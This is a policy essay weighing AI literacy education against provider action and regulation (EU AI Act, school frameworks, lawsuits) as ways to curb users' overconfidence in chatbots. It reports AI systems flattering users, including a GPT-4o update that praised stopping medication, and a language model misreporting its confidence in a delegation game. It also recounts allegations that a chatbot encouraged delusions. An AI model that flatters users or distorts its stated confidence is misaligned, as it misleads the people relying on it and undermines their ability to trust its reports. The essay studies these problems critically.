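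Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The same person can now cross without seeing the pylons, so seeing them adds nothing. Gans concludes that calibration is most valuable to users while a model is not good enough to use without it. A provider may therefore have less commercial reason to show users how uncertain its models' answers are as the models improve. That reason should last longer in medicine or law, where users can tolerate only a small risk of error. Gans's users know how risky the bridge is on average, but people who overestimate a model will use it anyway, so showing them where it is unreliable may win the provider no extra customers.

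Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a market in which customers care about accuracy. AI agents buy answers from language models and can pay to verify them before reselling them. Customers cannot see whether an agent has checked an answer, but they stop buying from an agent that delivers an invented one. When more customers care strongly about accuracy, agents check more and prices are higher.

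This discipline works only if customers discover the error. Suppose a provider can remove a 5% chance of a wrong answer by checking, and each error a customer discovers costs it $100 in future profit. If customers discover every error, checking is worth up to $5 an answer. If they discover one in ten, it is worth up to 50 cents. Overconfident customers discover fewer errors, so overconfidence weakens the market pressure that would otherwise reduce it. A course that taught people to find errors would raise the provider's return on checking, so education and better products can reinforce each other.

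People who notice a fault in a chatbot do not always stop using it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users regarded flattery as a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. Some responded by using the chatbot only for practical tasks, so they talked to it less, but the provider did not necessarily lose them as customers.

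Competition might also help by giving people several advisers with different biases. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that someone who consults several AIs with imperfect aims can do almost as well as with one perfectly aligned AI. One condition is that the person's own aims can be written as a weighted mixture of the AIs' aims, so that the AIs' biases can offset each other. Flattery seems unlikely to cancel out this way. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. A user who consults several of these chatbots may therefore get flattery from all of them.

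Users' own knowledge may also not be enough to correct for an AI's misreported confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) analyses an AI that reports its confidence to a person who decides whether to delegate work to it. In the two-round version of the game, truthful reporting is not an equilibrium. When the researchers put a current language model in the AI's position, it distorted its reports at nearly every level of confidence, always in the same direction. This eliminated most of the possible gains from delegation. Even a perfectly sophisticated user could not have recovered most of the loss, because the reports no longer contained the necessary information.

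If an AI reports "90%" both when its true confidence is 60% and when it is 90%, an informed user can learn to discount the figure on average, but education can't teach them to tell the 60% answers from the 90% ones. Only the provider can restore that distinction, so if providers have too little reason to report doubt honestly, education can only partly make up for it.

### What providers have done

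OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 illustrates why a provider might release a flattering model and then have reason to withdraw it. On April 25, the company released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering. Users shared examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding a decision to stop taking medication, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Users had seemed to like the new version in small-scale trials before the release. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, which it later promised to add, and it released the update anyway.

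Reputational pressure therefore worked within days on a fault that anyone could see in a screenshot. But an answer that sounds 95% sure when it should sound 60% sure does not look ridiculous, and people can detect the pattern only by checking many answers.

The reaction to GPT-5 suggested that providers also have a reason not to reduce sycophancy. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which gave sycophantic replies less than half as often in the company's own tests. Many users complained that it was cold and asked for the old model. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and made GPT-5 warmer. Those who complained may not have been typical users. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who did not know which model they were using, found the later GPT-5.2 more useful and more enjoyable than GPT-4o. They were also 5.6 percentage points more likely to want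 to use it again.

Providers have also made public commitments. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, models should avoid sycophancy and express uncertainty where it matters. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also calls for calibrated uncertainty. In 2025 the two companies tested each other's models for sycophancy, among other faults, and published the results. Outsiders can use these rules and tests to hold the companies to account. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also published *Who's in Charge?* and *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which counts against the idea that companies simply hide the problem.

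It is less clear whether these efforts have changed the products much. Among the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the rise could be due to chance. At that rate, they calculate, ordinary models would take about ten years to match the version they had deliberately made more sycophantic. The trend contradicts the fear that competition is making chatbots ever more flattering, but offers no sign that providers are reducing flattery overall. The measure covers only a model's first reply and does not test whether the model sounds too sure of facts.

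Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou reported in 2025 that language models included a disclaimer in about 26% of their answers to medical questions in 2022 and about 1% in 2025. This drop is weak evidence about overconfidence, because fixed warnings have had little effect in experiments, though critics sometimes cite it as proof that providers are becoming careless. It would matter more if providers had also removed advice to see a doctor in cases where the model was likely to be wrong.

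Business customers probably put the steadiest pressure on providers. A law firm that files an invented citation can face a fine and lose clients, so it has reason to check answers and to pay for a tool that needs less checking. It can also test a system on hundreds of past cases before buying, which a private user cannot. Private users will benefit if the provider builds the improvement into the model that everyone uses, but may not if the provider sells it as an extra. Lawsuits over chatbots' advice may add to the pressure.

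Premise 3 is thus too strong as it stands. Providers have good reason to remove faults that embarrass them or that large customers can measure. They have much less reason to correct an individual user's overconfidence, because the user seldom discovers the error and often rates the conversation highly. Scoring rules, independent tests and liability could change these incentives by making it more profitable to offer AI that expresses doubt honestly, even if users know no more than they do now.

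### Who pays for AI literacy courses

The profit motive may also distort AI literacy education, because AI companies pay for much of it. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, announced a $23 million training academy funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years. Google has promised $1 billion over three years for AI training and tools at American universities. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer their own free courses.

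This spending seems odd given Gabaix and Laibson's model, in which firms gain nothing by making customers wiser. One explanation is that the courses also create customers. A teacher who learns to plan lessons with a particular chatbot may keep using it, and so may the pupils. If so, we would expect sponsors to prefer lessons on writing prompts to lessons on when not to use the chatbot. Tully and colleagues also found that people who know less about AI are generally more eager to use it, which gives sponsors another reason to limit how much the courses teach about AI.

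The content of the courses only partly supports this. Anthropic's AI Fluency course, written with two academics, has four parts: deciding what to delegate, describing the task, judging the output and taking responsibility for it. Judging the output includes looking for factual errors and faulty reasoning. Experience AI, which the Raspberry Pi Foundation developed with Google DeepMind, teaches pupils how training data shape a model's predictions and avoids describing AI as if it were a person. OpenAI's Academy offers much practical instruction in using ChatGPT. These courses are respectable, but explaining that models make errors is the kind of teaching that has done worst in trials. Practice with scored answers has done better, but it would require the sponsor to supply examples of its own product's mistakes.

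Critics object that the companies are buying influence over what counts as literacy, and that a public school should not depend on a seller for advice about the seller's own product. Another worry, which Chater and Loewenstein raised about other industries, is that teaching individuals distracts from regulating companies. Defenders answer that pupils and teachers already use these tools, that few schools can afford to fund training on their own, and that companies know their models' failures best. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, has argued that teachers should help to shape the technology instead of having it imposed on them.

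Both sides can be right, since a sponsored course may be useful and still leave out whatever would hurt sales. A company can reach its target of 400,000 teachers without improving anyone's calibration, so enrolment figures cannot resolve the dispute. Schools could ask for an independent test in which teachers judge a mixture of right and wrong answers from the sponsor's own model and state their confidence in each. If a sponsor refused to fund such a test, or to let others publish the results, that refusal would be stronger grounds for criticism than the sponsorship itself.

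## What governments ask of schools, employers and providers

Premise 4 of the argument for education is that public education can reach enough people soon enough. Governments now require some employers to teach their staff about AI and have written guidance for schools. They have also begun to regulate providers, an option that the argument for education leaves out.

### The duty on European employers

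The best-known legal duty to teach people about AI is Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Since February 2025, it has applied to providers and to "deployers", meaning organisations and people who use an AI system in their work. Originally, they had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and anyone else who operated or used AI on their behalf, such as contractors, had sufficient AI literacy.

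Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had a weaker duty under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. They must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators argued that strict duties did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed replacing the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final law kept a binding duty, which lawyers describe in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) as an obligation of means, meaning that a company must make an effort but does not have to achieve a result.

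The weaker version took effect six days before national authorities gained their enforcement powers, so they could never enforce the stricter one. Those powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

Employers' effort is a poor substitute for results, because some lessons make people's decisions worse. A company might comply by giving staff a short text on how chatbots fail, but Estonian pupils rejected more good advice after reading a text like that. The European Commission warned in its *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written about the original duty, that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". The new law requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, which could still steer employers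 towards exercises in which staff judge whether answers are right or wrong and see their scores.

The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. This definition does not include calibration, so an accountant could meet it and still be 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time.

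Article 4 reaches adults who have left school, and an employer can update its course whenever it adopts a new model. But the definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so Article 4 does nothing for someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or their own tax return. A school that uses AI must support its teachers' AI literacy, but probably not its pupils', because pupils are not staff and do not use AI on the school's behalf.

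### Plans for schools

On 18 June 2026, the Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. It lists 22 competences and gives example lessons, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AILit Framework*. Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools* reports that the OECD's definition of AI literacy includes understanding how AI works, evaluating its output critically and using it responsibly. The 2025 draft included a competence in deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI's output. That requires telling good output from bad, a skill that should remain useful however much the models change.

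The framework lists competences but does not teach them. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes it as a "common reference", so ministries and teachers decide how to use it. The final version came 13 months after the draft, following feedback from over 2,000 people, according to the OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*.

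The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its survey of 15-year-olds. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run the survey, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. Pupils will use simulated social media and AI tools and judge how credible the content is, according to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*.

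The PISA 2029 test could become the largest measurement so far of how well teenagers tell right AI answers from wrong ones, but only if it contains enough right answers. If most of the material is faulty, a pupil who distrusts everything will score well. The test's designers should know of this danger. Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) wrote the first draft of *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* with experts including Jon Roozenbeek, a Cambridge psychologist who helped to develop games against misinformation. Other researchers have criticised such games for making players suspicious of true items as well as false ones. If the test also asked pupils how sure they were of each judgment, it would measure their calibration too.

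Governments may not learn how well pupils judge AI content until 2031, six years after the draft framework. The OECD (2026) published the main findings of its 2025 survey in September 2026 but will not publish the full results of that survey's test of digital learning until May 2027, and the 2029 round may take as long. The 2025 survey also shows how much AI literacy depends on teaching in other subjects. Almost two thirds of students reached the relevant level in solving problems with computational tools, but only half did so and also showed basic proficiency in reading, mathematics and science. A pupil who struggles with percentages will often miss a chatbot's mistakes with them, however much the pupil knows about chatbots.

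Even excellent school courses would take decades to reach most users. If adults range from 18 to about 78, each year's school-leavers make up about a sixtieth of them. A course that every school-leaver took from 2028 would reach a sixth of adults by 2038 and half by 2058.

### American and Estonian programmes

The United States has no national curriculum, so the federal government mainly offers money and encouragement. An executive order of April 2025 made it national policy to promote AI literacy. It set up a White House task force, called for more teacher training and created a student competition, the Presidential AI Challenge. In February 2026 the Department of Labor issued a voluntary framework for teaching AI literacy to workers and jobseekers. Its five content areas include evaluating AI output and directing AI tools effectively.

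The Labor Department's framework is meant for adults whom schools don't reach, but it helps them only if a state, college or employer offers a course based on it. Some states are going further with their own staff. Kennedy (2026), in *AI Literacy Review*, reports that an executive order in Utah requires state workers to take AI training. The habit of checking a figure against its source should stay useful longer than lessons in writing prompts for a particular chatbot, which may be out of date within a year.

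Estonia's programme, AI Leap, centres on chatbots. The state and private companies launched it in September 2025 to give about 20,000 pupils in the 10th and 11th grades access to AI tools and to train their teachers. Estonian pupils need to learn to judge chatbots' answers, since the control group in Puppart and Aru's study accepted more than half of ChatGPT's wrong ones.

To find out whether AI Leap improves pupils' calibration, the government would have to compare pupils' confidence in AI answers with the accuracy of those answers, both inside and outside the programme. Usage figures and exam results could not show this. The comparison becomes harder as the programme expands and fewer pupils remain outside it. Introducing the programme in randomly chosen schools first would have provided a fair comparison at little extra cost, and other countries could still do this.

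### Limits on AI in schools

In September 2026, according to Education Week, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. They are the two largest US school districts.

Limiting AI use could indirectly reduce overconfidence. Pupils who would otherwise copy from a chatbot learn more about the subject when they work out answers themselves, and Benk and Miller found that people who know more about a task are better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A ban also takes effect quickly, costs little and does not go out of date when a new model appears.

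But pupils can use chatbots at home, where no teacher sees which answers they accept. A strict ban would also rule out promising exercises like those in the French workshop, where pupils tried out prompts. A district could exempt such lessons, or let teachers show stored AI answers without giving pupils access to a chatbot.

None of these measures has calibration as its main aim.

| Measure | When it began | People it reaches | Main aim |
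|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 of the AI Act | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 | Staff of organisations that provide or use AI | Informed use at work |
| OECD and Commission framework | June 2026, with a test in 2029 | Pupils whose schools adopt it | Understanding, evaluating and using AI |
| US Labor Department framework | February 2026 | Workers and jobseekers who take a course based on it | Skills for work |
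| AI Leap in Estonia | September 2025 | Pupils in upper secondary school and their teachers | Learning with AI |
| Limits in New York and Los Angeles | Announced in September 2026 | Pupils in two districts | Learning without AI |

### Notices and awareness of automation bias

Two of the AI Act's rules for providers come close to addressing overconfidence. One is Article 50, in force since 2 August 2026, which requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. CMS's *EU AI Act transparency real world examples* suggests a notice such as "You are interacting with an AI system", and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The software company TrustArc says the rules are meant partly to help people "appropriately calibrate trust".

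A notice that an answer comes from an AI is unlikely to reduce overconfidence, because it does not tell people how often such answers are right. A similar banner had no measurable effect in the trial by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, and Colombatto and Fleming's results suggest that the label could even make an answer seem more confident.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, disregard their output and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI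 Act Update* (2026) explains. The first will apply from December 2027.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think Article 14 is the first EU rule to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as merely a duty to tell overseers that automation bias exists. Experiments give little reason to expect such notices to help much. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that the computerised aid could be wrong but still followed most of its mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely.

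Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act gives the explicit duty to the provider, while the deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer sets an official's daily caseload, which affects fatigue, and decides who answers for a mistake. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this should include awareness of automation bias.

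The rule could also make overseers too suspicious of AI advice. Because the Act mentions overreliance but not underreliance, a provider might protect itself by designing a system that encourages overseers to reject its advice too often. The resulting errors would harm the deployer and the people whose applications the overseers wrongly decided. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to mention both overreliance and underreliance.

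Enforcement will be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision does not prove automation bias. An official who approves a wrong recommendation may have deferred to the machine or may have considered the case carefully and misjudged it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine what overseers had learned about automation bias and how quickly they made decisions. For example, an official who spent five seconds on each of 200 recommendations before approving them would struggle to show that they had checked them.

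Many cases also have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider sets a fairness rule that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. If the system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the rule. But the employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law may not follow the provider's rule, so an overseer who accepts the selection has not clearly made a mistake.

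Neither rule does much about an ordinary chatbot that sounds too sure. The Commission has estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Article 5 of the Act applies more widely and bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. It might cover a chatbot that a company built to mislead customers, but it would be hard to apply to a confident tone that a chatbot learned in training because the people rating its answers liked it.

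Data-protection authorities have responded to false AI output mainly by demanding accuracy. Li and colleagues, who described the accuracy paradox, document this approach among British and European regulators and fear that it will increase blind trust. They note that Sweden's authority also mentions confidence thresholds and human review. A calibration rule would go further. It could require that about 90% of the answers a system presents as 90% certain turn out to be right in an independent test. A regulator could check this from the system's answers, without proving what any user was thinking. It would have to choose the test questions carefully, because a system can be well calibrated on trivia but overconfident about contracts.

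### Claims against companies

Courts can hold a company responsible for its chatbot's bad advice even without an AI-specific law. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about claiming a discount after the flight. The airline argued that the correct information was on another page of its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

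A court in the US state of Georgia was more favorable to providers in May 2025, when it ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented. It did so partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could make mistakes, so a reasonable reader would not have taken the accusation as fact. General warnings have done little to protect users in experiments, but they can protect a provider in court, which gives companies a legal reason to prefer them to a better signal of doubt.

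Governments can use consumer-protection law to challenge exaggerated claims about accuracy. In 2024, the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a severe error rate of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what its accuracy figures meant and how it had calculated them. Such explanations help users judge how accurate the system is overall, but not which summaries contain errors.

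The largest cases have so far produced only allegations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press, the eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

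The claims about delusions and medical advice come closest to addressing overconfidence. But even if the states win, a company could change its promises instead of its chatbot, unless a court or settlement also required changes to the product. The suits also concern severe harm, whereas someone who loses €200 because a chatbot stated a tax rule too confidently is unlikely to hire a lawyer. Attorneys general can sue on behalf of many people with small losses, but those people would first have to discover their mistakes.

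Product-liability law has similar gaps. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product from 9 December 2026, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses such as those from bad tax advice. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so parties could dispute whether a wrong medical answer is a defect in the software. In May 2025, a US federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the product was defective.

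### Whom experts hold responsible

Experts on AI mostly assign responsibility to developers and governments. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing 24 risks, including overreliance and unsafe use. They took account of each group's obligation and ability to act, and its part in causing the harm. Between rounds, they saw each other's ratings and reasons and could change their own, a procedure called the Delphi method.

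Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most risks. Users received a moderate rating at most, and members of the public affected by AI mostly received a 2 or 3. One expert compared AI with social media, where individuals share false information but platforms are the best place to intervene.

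This pattern may fit overreliance less well than other risks. Saeri and colleagues argue that organisations that deploy AI, and their users, would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the most severe harms, such as attacks with AI-designed weapons. But a hospital can do a good deal to reduce overreliance by giving doctors time to check a diagnosis. It also has reason to do so, because the experts rated health care's vulnerability to overreliance at a median of 4 out of 5. The experts agreed most about which groups had primary responsibility and less about which had a moderate share.

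The experts also gave inconsistent answers about how urgent overreliance is. It ranked eighth when all of them chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th when specialists rated the severity of the harm. A government that set priorities by severity alone would address overreliance late.

The ratings are opinions about who should act, not evidence of which remedy works. A government could agree that providers are responsible and still choose courses as the remedy, paid for by a tax on providers.

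### Education, voluntary action and regulation compared

| | Education | Voluntary provider action | Regulation of providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pupils, trained staff and people who choose a course | Everyone who uses the changed product | Everyone who uses a product covered by the rule |
| Speed | Months for an employer, decades for schools to reach most adults | Days to months | Usually years |
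| Evidence | Small trials with mixed results, mostly soon after teaching | Some good experiments, few of them in products that people use every day | Almost none on overconfidence itself |
| Who bears the cost | Taxpayers, employers and learners | The provider, perhaps through lost customers | The provider and its customers, and taxpayers for enforcement |

Teaching AI literacy to a billion chatbot users once would cost $60 billion, assuming $60 a person, the average cost of the financial-education courses described earlier. Providers might also change their models before everyone had finished. An employer can spend its training money better by teaching only the staff whose mistakes would do serious harm.

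Providers can act fastest. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. The AI Act's reference to automation bias was in the Commission's draft of April 2021 but will not apply until December 2027. However, a company can also reverse a voluntary change quickly, as OpenAI did when it brought back GPT-4o for subscribers who missed it. Laws take longer to make and undo, although Article 4 lasted less than 18 months in its original form.

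The evidence for regulation is weak because lawmakers have mostly required notices and awareness measures, which have done badly in experiments. They could instead require measures that have done better, such as accurate confidence figures. These requirements would apply to every provider, so none would lose customers to a rival that sounded more certain.

AI literacy teachers need recent figures on how often chatbots are wrong about different kinds of questions. If a law required providers to publish these figures for each new model, schools and employers could keep their courses up to date.
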